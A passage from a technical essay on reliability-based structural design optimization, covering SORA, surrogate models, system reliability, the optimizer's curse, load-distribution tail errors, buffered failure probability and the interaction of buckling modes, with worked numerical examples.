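1. Find the cheapest design that works when every random variable has its average value.
2. For each limit state, find the worst combination of loads and strengths at distance β_T from the origin.
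3. Find the cheapest design that survives those combinations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the design survives the worst combinations calculated for that design itself.

The bar in tension, with a target of 3.8, shows how quickly this can work:

| Cycle | Cheapest area | β at that area | Worst strength at distance 3.8 | Worst load at distance 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.893 | 2.240 |
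| 2 | 2.508 | 3.57 | 0.774 | 2.040 |
| 3 | 2.634 | 3.80 | 0.767 | 2.021 |

Each new area is the previous row's worst load divided by its worst strength. The first cycle gives a bar that fails half the time, and by the third the area is correct to three decimal places. In effect, SORA calculates safety factors for this particular bar and corrects them as the design changes.

Single-loop methods go further and remove the inner search altogether. Some add the mathematical conditions for a most probable failure point to the main optimization. A related method, sequential approximate programming, updates an estimate of the worst point once per design step without searching for it in full. Lopez and Beck compared it with SORA and the two double-loop methods on three problems. This table shows the average saving in computation relative to the reliability index approach:

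| Problem | Performance measure approach | SORA | Sequential approximate programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three limit states, two variables | 20% | 42% | 77% |
| Short column | 43% | 66% | 86% |
| Steel plate, finite-element model | 67% | 56% | 88% |

In one version of the plate problem, the slowest method took 3 hours 20 minutes and 816 finite-element runs, while the fastest took 27 minutes and 96 runs. The 2021 review *Structural System Reliability* cites a comparison in which a double loop needed 50 to 380 times as many function evaluations as a single loop. The reduction in computation depends heavily on the problem and the programming, and Lopez and Beck wanted more benchmarks before drawing firm conclusions.

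All these methods inherit FORM's errors when they use it to estimate reliability. In an example from *Reliability-based Topology Optimization using Large Deviation Theory*, SORA with FORM was supposed to keep a beam's failure probability below 0.01, but a check with 10,000 simulated cases gave 0.04. The paper attributes the difference to FORM's flat approximation of a curved boundary. That explanation may be incomplete, because the beam in this example fails by bending too much, and the amount of bending depends on the load and stiffness in a way that should make the boundary almost flat. Incomplete convergence could also have contributed.

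Loads that vary over time need another correction. Hu and Du (2015), in *Reliability-Based Design Optimization Under Stationary Stochastic Process Loads*, point out that a design can meet the target at each instant and still miss it over the whole period. Their version of SORA therefore searches for a stricter instantaneous target. It starts with a β 20% higher and typically finishes in three to five cycles.

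Most of these algorithms also improve a starting design in small steps, so they can stop at a design that is the best only among similar designs. Lopez and Beck describe tests on a car exhaust system with 144 constraints, where different methods and starting points produced different final designs.

### What researchers can solve now

Much recent work replaces the slow model with a surrogate, a fast approximation fitted to a limited number of runs. Kriging, the most common type, predicts g from the design variables and all the random variables. Moustapha and Sudret say that it performs much worse with more than about 20 inputs. They instead fit formulas that predict the whole distribution of g from the design variables alone. The optimizer can then calculate the failure probability of any design almost instantly.

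Their largest example is a three-storey frame in an earthquake, with three stiffnesses to choose and 2,003 random variables, nearly all of which describe the ground motion. After fitting the formulas to 1,000 runs, they could optimize the frame in a few seconds, and the typical cost was within about 5% of a reference solution. Kriging was infeasible for a problem this large. In another example, a truss with 334 inputs, Kriging took one to five hours and gave designs about 35% cheaper than the reference, because the surrogate accounted for almost none of the risk of failure.

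The new formulas are harder to fit than Kriging, though, and extra runs did not always improve them. The permitted failure probability was also 1% or 5% (a β of 2.3 or 1.6) in all four examples, so they do not test the method at the much lower probabilities required of buildings.

In the 2026 topology optimization's three-dimensional example, the optimizer set the amount of material in each of 66,490 small elements, but only three quantities were random. It used ten random samples per step and corrected the failure probability by subset simulation every 20 steps. Neither paper covers a problem with both thousands of design variables and thousands of random ones.

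### Why the cheapest design sits on the limit

An optimizer removes material as long as there is reliability to spare, so the reliability constraint is normally active at the end. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard conditions for a constrained optimum, express this argument in mathematical form. For one reliability constraint and smooth functions, they are

∇c(d) = λ∇β(d)

λ ≥ 0

β(d) ≥ β_T

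λ(β(d) − β_T) = 0

Here ∇c and ∇β list how cost and reliability change with each dimension, and λ is a number found as part of the solution. The last condition requires that either λ is zero or the design meets its target exactly. If λ were zero, the first condition would require ∇c to be zero too, but ∇c can't be zero because making any dimension larger costs money. So λ must be positive, and the reliability constraint is active, meaning that the design meets its target exactly.

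λ is the extra cost per unit increase in the target β. For the bar at a β of 3.8, it is 0.56 square millimetres of steel, so raising the target by 0.1 would take about 2% more steel. In a structure with many dimensions, the first condition also means that the last unit of money spent on each dimension raises β by the same amount. Otherwise the engineer could save money by moving material from one part to another.

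The argument has several exceptions:

- Steel may come only in fixed sizes. If bars are available in steps of 0.25 square millimetres, the smallest acceptable area is 2.75 and β is 4.0.
- Manufacturing may require a minimum dimension. With a minimum area of 3, the bar has a β of 4.4 and nothing can be removed.
- Another requirement may need more material than the reliability constraint does. A floor stiff enough not to bounce may be much stronger than it has to be.
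- The objective may reward something besides low cost. The topology optimization minimized a weighted sum of flexibility and volume, so in principle extra stiffness could be worth paying for even after the design met its reliability target.

The cheapest design can be exactly at the limit of several constraints at once. Moustapha and Sudret's buckling formula holds only if the height of the column's cross-section is no greater than its width. Their cheapest column has equal height and width, and it exactly meets the reliability limit.

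Published optimal designs generally lie at or near the limit on failure probability. The reference solution for Moustapha and Sudret's truss lies on the constraint boundary. The three topology designs had failure probabilities of 0.009, 0.0012 and 0.012, where the limits were 0.01, 0.001 and 0.01. In the two cases that ended above the limit, the researchers had set the algorithm to aim for half the permitted probability. Tian, Zuniga and colleagues (2024), in *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints*, observe that optimal designs also typically lie on the boundary when the designer does not know in advance which designs will work. Because the optimizer leaves no reliability to spare, any error in the estimated β carries over to the reliability of the finished design.

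### A limit for each failure mode or one for the whole system

A structure can fail in many ways, and limiting the probability of each one does not directly limit the probability that at least one occurs. A series system, such as a chain, fails if any component fails. Its failure probability is between that of its weakest component and the sum of the failure probabilities of all its components. Ten components that each have a β of 3.8 give a system β between about 3.2 and 3.8, depending on how strongly their failures are correlated. A parallel system fails only if all its components fail, so requiring a β of 3.8 for every component may be wasteful.

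For a mixture of the two, *Structural System Reliability* uses cut sets, which are groups of components whose joint failure brings down the system. If C_k is the k-th group, the single constraint is

P[at least one group C_k has gᵢ(d, X) ≤ 0 for every i in C_k] ≤ P_T

where P_T is the permitted failure probability of the system. This is harder to calculate than separate limits, partly because the failure of one member shifts its load to others, and the engineer may have to search through many possible sequences of failures.

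A system limit also lets the optimizer divide the permitted risk between failure modes. Acar, Kumar and colleagues, in *Approximate Probabilistic Optimization Using Exact-Capacity-Approximate-Response-Distribution (ECARD)*, studied a cantilever beam that could fail by overstress or by bending more than 2.25 inches. They first minimized its weight under a safety factor of 1.5 on the loads, then under a limit of 0.0027 on the sum of the two failure probabilities:

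| Design | Cross-section, square inches | Probability of overstress | Probability of excessive bending | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety factor | 10.04 | 0.00009 | 0.00265 | 0.00275 |
| System limit | 9.44 | 0.00233 | 0.00037 | 0.00270 |

The second beam is 6% lighter and has a slightly lower total failure probability, but it is 25 times as likely to be overstressed. Under the system limit, bending too far and breaking are equally bad, so a designer who cares more about breaking needs a separate, stricter limit on the probability of overstress.

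Standard SORA cannot divide the risk like this because it needs a target for each mode before it starts. Some later methods treat those targets as extra design variables. Royset, Der Kiureghian and Polak (2004), in *Reliability-Based Optimal Design*, instead replaced the probabilities with better-behaved functions to separate optimization from reliability analysis for entire series systems.

### When optimization under safety factors lowers reliability

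Moses argued in 1973 that a structure optimized under fixed safety factors will usually have a higher failure probability than an unoptimized one that satisfies the same code. Codes generally apply safety factors to individual members, such as beams and columns. An unoptimized structure tends to have a few critical members and many that are stronger than necessary, perhaps because the designer rounded up or used one size throughout. An optimizer removes the excess strength until many members only just satisfy the code. Later studies by Feng and Moses and by Frangopol and Klisinski found that, in some cases, optimized structures also had less redundancy and smaller margins against overload than conventional designs.

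Suppose a structure has ten members that fail independently, and the structure fails if any one of them does. The code in effect requires each member to have a β of at least 3.0. In the conventional design, one member has a β of 3.0 and the other nine have 4.0, so the structure's failure probability is about 1 in 610. In the optimized design, all ten members have a β of 3.0 and the probability is about 1 in 75. Both designs satisfy the code, but the optimized one is about eight times as likely to fail.

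In their second example, Acar and colleagues minimized the weight of a ten-bar truss under safety factors, and again most of the design ended up at the limit, with eight of the ten members exactly at their allowable stress. No member had a failure probability above 0.011, but the probabilities summed to 0.041, which is an upper bound on the chance that at least one member fails. They then minimized the weight again while holding the sum at 0.041. The optimizer made the four lightest members three to four and a half times as large in cross-section and trimmed the other six, which reduced the total weight from 1,498 to 1,407 pounds. Making the small members so thin had saved very little weight in the safety-factor design, and three of them accounted for more than three-quarters of its calculated risk.

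RBDO can have the same problem if it limits only the failure probability of each member, because it too will bring many members to their limits. Limiting the failure probability of the whole structure as well prevents this for the failure modes in the calculation, as long as the model also captures how those modes interact, which can be difficult with buckling.

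## Errors in the probability model and how optimization selects them

The bar with an area of 2.63 has a β of 3.8 if its load follows a normal distribution. Suppose the load follows a Gumbel distribution instead, which describes the largest of many independent values, such as the highest wind speed in a year. The probability that a Gumbel load stays below s is

exp(−exp(−(s − u)/b))

With b = 0.265 and u = 0.847, the load's mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.34, as before. But the bar's failure probability is now about 1.9 in 1,000, roughly 27 times the permitted 7 in 100,000, and β is only 2.9. The calculation used the right limit state but the wrong shape for the load's distribution.

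### The tail of the load

The two loads are hard to tell apart until they become rare:

| Chance of a higher load | Normal load | Gumbel load |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.79 | 2.07 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.05 | 2.68 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.26 | 3.29 |

The load at the bar's most probable failure point was about 2.02. A normally distributed load exceeds this about once in 740 draws, and a Gumbel-distributed load about once in 84. With the Gumbel load, a β of 3.8 requires an area of 3.62, which is 37% more steel.

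Ben-Haim and Elishakoff raised this problem early, in *Convex Models of Uncertainty in Applied Mechanics* (1990). In *A Non-Probabilistic Concept of Reliability*, Ben-Haim (1994) traces it to how engineers choose distributions. An engineer usually picks a type of distribution first and then fits its mean and standard deviation to data. Nearly all of the data describe ordinary events, so the fitted distribution can be accurate for them and badly wrong for catastrophes. The resulting design may be unsafe or wastefully strong.

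Ben-Haim's numerical example is weaker than the argument. Ben-Haim calculates that a tiny error in the pressure distribution for a tube can make it ten times as likely to burst as intended, but gets this result by using a formula outside the range for which it was derived. Under the paper's own assumptions, the error barely changes the probability.

In *Uncertainties in Obtaining High Reliability from Stress-Strength Models*, Neal, Matthews and Vangel of a US Army materials laboratory started with a component that fails once in a million uses when stress and strength are both normally distributed. They then supposed that 1% of specimens came from a population with four times the usual standard deviation in strength. The component now failed 1,011 times in a million, although the old and new strength distributions were almost indistinguishable on a graph. They also drew 100 strength values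 from a known normal distribution and found that six candidate distributions, some contaminated in this way, all passed a goodness-of-fit test against those values.

(The Gumbel load is easier to detect than this. It is noticeably lopsided, and a few dozen yearly maxima would often reveal that.)

The sensitivity depends on how rare the failures are. When Neal and colleagues started with a reliability of 95%, contaminating 5% of the specimens did not change the result. Grigoriu, Veneziano and Cornell (1979), in *Probabilistic Modelling as Decision Making*, likewise considered the choice of distribution most troublesome where engineers demand high reliability and have little data. Structural design meets both conditions, because building codes require high reliability and there are few records of extreme loads.

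### Standard distributions

Code writers respond by standardizing the distributions. In *Reliability*, a chapter of its model code, JCSS tells engineers to calculate failure probabilities from these standard types and to test any other type on representative data. In *Annex C*, JCSS acknowledges that results can be very sensitive to the tail of the distribution. It suggests lognormal distributions for many material properties and usually a Gumbel distribution for the largest load in a period. If several distributions fit the data equally well, JCSS recommends the one that gives the lowest reliability.

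This makes one engineer's β comparable with another's, even if neither gives the true frequency of failure. Ditlevsen and Madsen, in *Structural Reliability Methods*, develop a code format along these lines, which they call a "formal reliability evaluation system." Freudenthal took a similar view of complex structures. In a passage that Neal and colleagues quote, he wrote that nobody could check the probabilities by observation, so they served only as a scale for comparing designs.

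The reply works best when a wrong distribution affects every design about equally. Under normal distributions, a second bar whose load has a standard deviation of 0.10 instead of 0.34 needs an area of 1.77 for a β of 3.8. If its load is really Gumbel, its failure probability rises to about 3.6 in 10,000, which is five times the permitted level. For the first bar the factor was 27. An optimizer using the normal model would treat the two bars as equally safe, even though the first is more than five times as likely to fail under Gumbel loads.

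Numerical error is also possible with standard distributions. JCSS allows an approximate calculation method to overestimate β by up to 5% of the target. A design calculated to meet a target of 3.8 could therefore have a correct β of 3.61, which doubles the failure probability even if the load model is right.

### How a search selects errors

Suppose an engineer has 13 candidate designs with true β values of 3.0, 3.1 and so on up to 4.2. Safer designs cost more. The engineer knows the costs but has to estimate each β. Each estimate has an independent error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, so the estimates are right on average. The engineer chooses the cheapest design whose estimated β is at least 3.8.

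A design with a true β of 3.0 has a 0.4% chance of being estimated at 3.8 or higher and so appearing good enough. The chance is 16% for a true β of 3.5 and 37% for 3.7. Eight of the candidates are below the target, and the engineer avoids them only if all eight estimates come out below 3.8. Multiplying their separate probabilities gives a 33% chance of that, so the chosen design misses the target about two times in three.

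The chosen design's estimated β averages about 4.0, so the engineer would think it was more reliable than required. Its true β averages about 3.65. The average failure probability of the chosen designs is 1.8 in 10,000, two and a half times the permitted level.

A more thorough search makes this worse. If the candidates are spaced 0.05 apart instead of 0.1, with equally noisy independent estimates, the chosen design misses the target 92% of the time. There are now 16 inadequate designs, and each has its own chance of looking adequate.

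The result depends on the errors being independent. If one shared error raised or lowered all 13 estimates, the chosen design would miss only 37% of the time. Real errors are usually a mixture of shared and independent ones. A wrong load distribution affects every candidate to some extent, while simulation noise can differ from one design to the next. Errors that differ between designs leave more room for the search to exploit them.

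Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in business decisions. A manager who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased, because overestimated options are more likely to win. In their simulation with three equally good options, the winner's true value was on average 0.85 standard deviations below its estimate. (With 30 such options, the gap would be about 2.0.)

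The gap shrinks when one option is better than the others, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their correction (2007) raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 for options whose true values were one standard deviation apart. In RBDO the overestimate affects a constraint instead of the value that the engineer is maximizing, but the mechanism is the same, because a design that is too weak can be selected only if its reliability is overestimated.

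Searches can also exploit errors that don't come from noise. For example, FORM accounts for only one failure point. In the problem that Buckingham and colleagues study, the most reliable design has at least n + 1 equally probable failure points in n dimensions. With ten dimensions and eleven such points, FORM could understate the failure probability by a factor of up to about eleven.

### Evidence from optimized designs

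Yeh (2026), in *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, checked designs for electric-vehicle power electronics that an optimizer had found using surrogates. The task was to choose layer thicknesses and a ceramic that would reduce warping, stress in the ceramic and strain in the solder. It had no limit on failure probability, so it was not strictly RBDO. Each run of the full finite-element model took almost three hours. Yeh ran it for 60 designs, fitted surrogates to 48 of them, searched for better designs and then ran the full model on selected winners.

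The surrogate's predictions of warping were off by only 0.5% on average. But the optimizers chose designs at the edges of the permitted range, where the surrogate underestimated ceramic stress by up to 26%. Yeh added the new runs to the data and repeated the search twice, which cut this error to between 1% and 10%. None of the confirmed designs had lower ceramic stress than the best of the original 60, so the apparent improvement came from the surrogate's error. Yeh treats the stress results as indicative, because they also depend on how finely the model divides the ceramic.

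Similar evidence comes from RBDO itself. *On buffered failure probability in design and optimization of structures* (Rockafellar and Royset, 2010) re-estimated the reliability of two optimized designs reported in other publications. The estimated failure probability of a vehicle part was 0.00347, nearly three times the permitted 0.0013. For a seven-bar truss, the estimate was 0.00153 and the limit was 0.00135, an excess the paper attributes to stopping the algorithm before it had fully converged. Two examples don't establish a typical error, and neither shows how much of the excess came from selection.

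A surrogate can also be accurate enough for this not to matter. On the buckling column, Moustapha and Sudret found that Kriging's optimal cost was within about 0.02% of the correct value using 100 model runs. In their test of a corroding beam with 103 random variables, Kriging's cost was wrong by 4.7% with 250 runs and still wrong by 3.3% with 1,500, because it misplaced the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable designs. Their own formulas got within 1% using 250 runs.

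### Checking again and asking for confidence

The simplest remedy for selection is to estimate the winner's reliability again with fresh samples or a better model. The error in the new estimate did not affect which design was chosen, so selection does not bias it upward. If the engineer in the 13-design example accepts only a design that passes two independent estimates, the chance of missing the target falls from 67% to 22%. Some risk remains because the engineer discards designs that fail the second check and keeps searching until one passes both, either because it meets the target or because both estimates were too high.

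Confidence-based RBDO requires the engineer to show with, say, 95% confidence that a design meets its target. With an error of 0.3, this raises the required estimate of β from 3.8 to about 4.3. If the list of candidates continues up to 4.7, the chosen design misses the target only 4% of the time and has an average β of 4.15. For the bar, a β of 4.15 requires 8% more steel than 3.8.

More computing can reduce this penalty by reducing the error. *Reliability-based design optimization using kriging surrogates and subset simulation* quantifies the surrogate's prediction error and adds model runs during the optimization to shrink it.

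However, the stated confidence applies to one design at a time. When candidates are spaced 0.05 apart, an engineer who asks for 95% confidence misses the target 9% of the time rather than 5%. The method also needs an error estimate that includes errors in the probability model. If the 0.3 covers only simulation noise, the method doesn't account for a load distribution with the wrong tail.

### Treating unknown parameters as random

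Engineers can also include their own ignorance in the failure probability. If θ stands for the unknown parameters, such as the true mean and standard deviation of the load, JCSS's formula averages over them:

average failure probability = ∫ P(failure | θ) f(θ) dθ

Here f(θ) describes how plausible each value is, given the data.

Suppose the steel in the bar has no scatter, and an engineer has 20 yearly maximum loads with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.34. If the engineer treats these estimates as exact, a β of 3.8 requires an area of 2.29. But 20 observations determine a standard deviation only to within about 16%. If the loads are normal and the engineer starts with no other information about them, the average failure probability at that area is about 7.5 in 10,000, ten times the target. Meeting the target takes an area of 2.65, or 16% more steel, though more data would reduce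 the extra steel needed.

The same averaging can cover doubt about the type of distribution. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that the load follows a normal distribution and a 10% chance that it follows a Gumbel distribution. The original bar's average failure probability is then 2.6 in 10,000, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the Gumbel case. Increasing the bar's area to 2.95 brings the average back to the target but uses 12% more steel.

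Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is also Bayesian. It moves each estimate towards what the engineer expected before seeing it, and adjusts noisier estimates more strongly. In the 13-design example, a reasonable starting expectation is the candidates' average β of 3.6, with a standard deviation of 0.37. A design then needs an original estimate of 3.93 for its adjusted estimate to reach 3.8, and the chance of missing the target falls from 67% to 42%. That is still high because the adjusted estimate is a best guess with no margin for error.

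These methods average only over the possibilities the engineer includes. If the engineer assigns zero probability to the load following a Gumbel distribution, the methods do not protect the design against that case, however carefully they treat the mean and standard deviation.

### The buffered failure probability

A floor that sags a millimetre too far and a floor that collapses count equally towards an ordinary failure probability. Rockafellar and Royset give an example of two structures carrying a load of 100, each with a failure probability of 4.3 in 10,000. The first has a normally distributed strength, which falls short of the load by more than 2 with a probability of 2.6 in 10,000. The second has a strength that is never below 98.4, so it can fall short by at most 1.6.

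Their alternative is the buffered failure probability. The calculation ranks the possible outcomes by g, starting with the worst, and includes outcomes until their average g reaches zero. The total probability of the included outcomes is the buffered failure probability. It is at least as large as the ordinary failure probability because it includes some near misses to balance the failures, and more severe failures require more near misses. In the example, the two structures have buffered probabilities of 11.3 and 9.7 in 10,000, and the lower figure belongs to the one that fails less severely.

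When g is normal, the buffered failure probability is Φ(−k), where k solves

φ(k)/Φ(−k) = β

and φ is the standard normal density. For a β of 3.8, k is about 3.55 and the buffered probability is 1.9 in 10,000. Holding the buffered probability to 7 in 100,000 instead raises the required β to 4.03, which takes 5% more steel.

Rockafellar and Royset's truss used about 15% more material than the earlier design and had an ordinary failure probability of 0.00047, below the limit of 0.00135. Their vehicle part was about 1% heavier than the earlier one and about a fifth as likely to fail. Optimizing the truss took about 19 seconds, compared with more than an hour for the earlier method, because the new constraint turned the problem into one that standard software solves reliably.

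Much of the extra safety comes from applying the same numerical limit to a stricter measure. When Rockafellar and Royset relaxed the limit for the truss to 0.0041, the buffered probability of the earlier design, they got practically the same design. They also treat the distribution of loads and strengths as known. Under the Gumbel load, the bar with 5% more steel still has a failure probability of 1.2 in 1,000, about 17 times the target.

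### Designing for the worst plausible distribution

Distributionally robust design judges each design by the worst distribution in a set, called an ambiguity set. Dapogny, Prando and Thibert (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Shape and Topology Optimization*, argue for this because engineers never know the true distribution and often reconstruct it from a few observations. In one version, the set contains every distribution within a certain distance of the estimated one, measured by how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other. In another, it contains every distribution whose mean and variance are close to reference values. The paper mostly applies the method to a design's average performance, but it also covers a measure of the design's worst outcomes that is closely related to the buffered failure probability. It reports finding very few earlier applications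 to engineering design.

The more load distributions the set includes, the larger the bar may have to be. For the bar made of steel with no scatter, suppose the engineer knows only the mean and standard deviation of the load. By a standard inequality, the chance that the load exceeds its mean by t standard deviations can be as high as 1/(1 + t²). Reducing this to 7 in 100,000 requires a t of about 118 and an impractical area of about 41, compared with 2.29 for a normal load. If the set contains only the normal and Gumbel loads, the original bar needs an area of 3.62.

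Here is how the original bar fares under each rule if its load turns out to be Gumbel:

| Rule used to size the bar | Area | Extra steel | Failure probability under the Gumbel load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load, β of 3.8 | 2.63 | none | 1.9 in 1,000 |
| Normal load, buffered limit | 2.77 | 5% | 1.2 in 1,000 |
| Normal load, estimated β of 4.3 for confidence | 2.93 | 11% | 7 in 10,000 |
| 10% chance of a Gumbel load | 2.95 | 12% | 7 in 10,000 |
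| Worst of normal and Gumbel loads | 3.62 | 37% | 7 in 100,000 |

Only the last bar meets the target, and only because the engineer thought to include the Gumbel load. A load with an even heavier tail would make that bar miss the target too. All five rules also account only for the bar being pulled apart, so none of them would help if it rusted through.

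## Failure modes that the calculation leaves out

Rust is an unmodelled failure mode of the bar in tension, meaning a way of failing that has no limit state in the calculation. Every real structure has unmodelled failure modes. Thoft-Christensen (2008), in *Papers*, explains that a structure can fail in too many ways for an engineer to include them all.

A single missing effect can make a large difference. Matsumura, Haftka and Kim, in *Contribution of Building-Block Test to Discover Unexpected Failure Modes*, represent an unexpected mode as an error far larger than the designer thought possible. Their designer calculates a stress of 80 and allows for an error of 10% either way, but some behaviour missing from the model makes the true stress 100. The strength has a mean of 115 and a standard deviation of 9%, and manufacturing adds a 5% variation in stress. With these figures, the designer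 would calculate a failure probability of about 2 in 1,000 when the true value is about 1 in 10. (The paper prints 0.03 and 0.25, which seem to measure how much the stress and strength distributions overlap, not how often stress exceeds strength.)

Conventional designs can also fail in unmodelled modes, but they usually contain some material that no calculation required. This material may happen to resist an unmodelled mode, and an optimizer removes it.

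### Strength that no limit state needs

Suppose a beam has width b and height h, and the model's only limit state is bending under a vertical load. The beam's bending strength is proportional to bh² vertically and to b²h sideways. The steel and load are the same as for the bar in tension, and the units are chosen so that the vertical strength is C × bh². A target β of 3.8 then requires bh² to be 2.634. The beam also has to resist an occasional sideways load with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.15, but the model omits this load.

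The cross-sectional area is bh, which equals 2.634/h for any beam that exactly meets the target. The optimizer therefore makes the beam taller and thinner until it reaches whatever limit the engineer has set on height. All four of these beams have a calculated β of 3.8:

| Height | Width | Area | Probability of sideways failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.91 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 1.75 | 0.86 | 1.51 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
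| 2.00 | 0.66 | 1.32 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2.50 | 0.42 | 1.05 | 0.18 |

The square beam uses more material than it needs to carry a vertical load, but its width makes sideways failure practically impossible. The thinnest beam uses 45% less material but has only a sixth of the square beam's sideways strength, because that strength is proportional to the cube of the cross-sectional area. Its calculated failure probability is still 7 in 100,000 because the calculation leaves out sideways failure.

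Raising the target β is an inefficient way to prevent sideways failure. With the height still at 2.5, a β of 4.7 takes 21% more material and reduces the chance of sideways failure from 18% to 1.6%. If the engineer instead adds a sideways limit state with a β of 3.8, the lightest beam has a height of 1.92 and a width of 0.71. This beam takes 30% more material than the thinnest one but is still 28% lighter than the square one, so the engineer could have safely kept most of the saving by including the second failure mode.

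*Reliability-based design optimization of imperfect shells using adaptive kriging meta-models* (Dubourg, Bourinet and Sudret, 2012) describes a similar case, the optimization of a section of submarine hull. A T-shaped ring inside the hull stiffens it against water pressure. The ring's web, the upright of the T, can fold sideways, which engineers call frame tripping. The simpler of the study's two models did not include this failure mode, so the researchers kept a rule from a British pressure-vessel standard that limits the web's height to about 25 times its thickness.

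When the researchers designed for worst-case conditions, the simpler model gave a web 202 mm high and 8 mm thick, exactly at the old rule's limit. Without the rule, the optimizer would presumably have made the web thinner still. The detailed finite-element model gave a web 186 mm high and 19 mm thick. When the researchers switched to RBDO with a target β of 6, the simpler model gave a web 12 mm thick, which was still more slender than the detailed model's but no longer at the limit. The old rule therefore affected one of the two optimizations, and only because the researchers already knew which failure mode the simpler model lacked.

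Saving material does not always increase the danger from unmodelled failure modes. For example, a lighter building experiences smaller forces in an earthquake. But an optimizer does not account for modes outside the model, so any protection against them that remains in the design is there by luck.

### Interaction between buckling modes

A slender column under compression can bow sideways long before its material crushes. Engineers call this overall buckling, or Euler buckling. If the column has thin walls, the walls can also ripple, which is local buckling. Moving the walls further apart without adding material makes the column harder to bow, but it makes the walls wider and thinner, so they ripple at a lower load. For a perfect column, the best compromise is the design whose overall and local buckling loads are equal.

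An RBDO problem with one limit state for each kind of buckling tends towards a design where both constraints are active. Even if each limit state is correct for a perfect column, the two can leave out the effects of interaction between the buckling modes.

Warner Koiter, a Dutch engineer, argued in 1945 that small imperfections explained most of the gap between the predicted and measured buckling loads of thin shells. In 1962, he and Miroslav Skaloud warned that structures with equal local and overall buckling loads might be especially sensitive to imperfections, which could weaken or destroy the apparent optimum (recounted in Bushnell, 1981, *Buckling of Shells*). John Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt made the general case in a 1974 paper, "Dangers of Structural Optimization".

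The proof came from van der Neut (1969), in *The interaction of local buckling and column failure of thin-walled compression members*. Van der Neut analysed a column made of two flat plates, called flanges, with idealized webs holding them apart. It collapses like this:

1. The flanges are never perfectly flat. As the load approaches the local buckling load, their slight waves become deeper.
2. A wavy flange shortens partly by deepening its waves, so it resists further compression less than a flat one. A fully rippled flange keeps only about 41% of its stiffness.
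3. The column resists bowing through the stiffness of its flanges, so the overall buckling load falls too.
4. The designer has set that load equal to the local buckling load, with nothing to spare. The column therefore bows before it reaches either calculated load.
5. Bowing compresses one flange further, which deepens its waves and makes it less stiff again.

The collapse can also begin with a slightly bent column, because bending adds compression to one side and makes that side ripple early. A rippled plate can carry more load after it buckles, and a bowed column does not suddenly lose its strength, but the two kinds of buckling together can cause a sudden collapse.

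The interaction can occur even when both flanges are perfectly flat, as van der Neut explained in a letter to Bushnell. If the column bows at the local buckling load, one flange ripples and keeps only a fraction η = 0.41 of its stiffness, while the other unloads at full stiffness. The column's bending stiffness falls to 2η/(1 + η), or 58% of its original value. The column can be stable at that point only if its overall buckling load is at least 1/0.58, or about 1.7, times the local one, and a design with equal loads falls far short of this.

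### How much strength the column loses

A simple approximation gives the size of the loss. Assume that the waves keep their shape as they grow. Let w be their initial depth and x their depth under load, both as fractions of the flange's thickness. If p is the load as a fraction of the local buckling load, then for steel

p = 1 − w/x + 0.236(x² − w²)

and the fraction of the flange's stiffness that remains is

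η = (w + 0.471x³)/(w + 1.153x³)

The column bows when p = rη, where p is the load divided by the local buckling load, η is the fraction of stiffness that remains, and r is the overall buckling load of a perfect column divided by its local buckling load. If r is 1 and the initial waves are 1% of the thickness, the column bows when the waves have grown to 11% of the thickness. It then has 91% of its stiffness and carries 91% of the local buckling load.

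The next table shows the loss of strength, relative to a perfect column, for a design with equal buckling loads and for one that would bow at half the local buckling load:

| Initial depth of waves | Loss if the overall load is half the local load | Loss if the loads are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of thickness | under 0.1% | 9% |
| 10% of thickness | 4% | 23% |
| 20% of thickness | 11% | 30% |

For the design with equal loads, even slight waviness in the flanges noticeably weakens the column. When the waves are shallow, the loss of strength grows roughly with the square root of the waviness, so halving the waviness reduces the loss by only about 30%. The calculation also assumes that the column as a whole starts out straight, and a slight bow would weaken it further.

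Experiments support the theory. Bushnell describes tests by Thompson, Tulk and Walker on plastic panels with stiffening ribs. They gave each panel waves of known depth by heating it, loading it and letting it cool. The panels were most sensitive to imperfections when their local and overall buckling loads were equal. In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues compressed five aluminium panels that they had designed with an optimization program based on standard buckling theory. All five showed significant interaction between buckling modes when they collapsed.

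Sensitivity to imperfections also appears in more complicated optimized structures. In *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames*, Ferrari and Sigmund (2025) used an optimizer to set the stiffness of each of the 1,504 small bars in a column, making the column as stiff as possible with a fixed amount of material and a required minimum buckling load. They then simulated each design with a sideways push of one-thousandth of the main load.

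When the bars could carry only tension and compression, the two optimized columns failed at 90% and 88% of their predicted buckling loads. The column that failed at 88% had the stricter buckling requirement, and it collapsed suddenly because of a local failure at its foot. Columns whose bars could also resist bending failed at 99% and 98% of their predicted loads. The starting design, which spread the material evenly, reached 105% of its predicted load without failing.

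These losses are relative to the predictions. The column that failed at 88% of its predicted load still carried about 1.8 times the buckling load predicted for the starting design. The optimized column would please an engineer who tested its strength, but anyone who relied on the calculated strength could overload it.

### Including the imperfections in the optimization

According to Bushnell, Thompson and Lewis optimized van der Neut's column with imperfections included and found that it still had an optimum, though a weaker one at slightly different dimensions. With small imperfections, the best column had an overall buckling load somewhat below its local one. With larger imperfections, the optimum moved back in the other direction.

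Under the approximation above, this shift can make little difference. Suppose the column keeps the same weight and proportions as its flanges become narrower and thicker, and the initial waves are 10% of the flange thickness. The design with equal buckling loads carries 77% of the perfect column's load. The best design has flanges about 5% narrower and carries 80%. Changing the dimensions recovers only about 3 of the 23 percentage points lost, and the engineer has to allow for the other 20 in the calculated strength.

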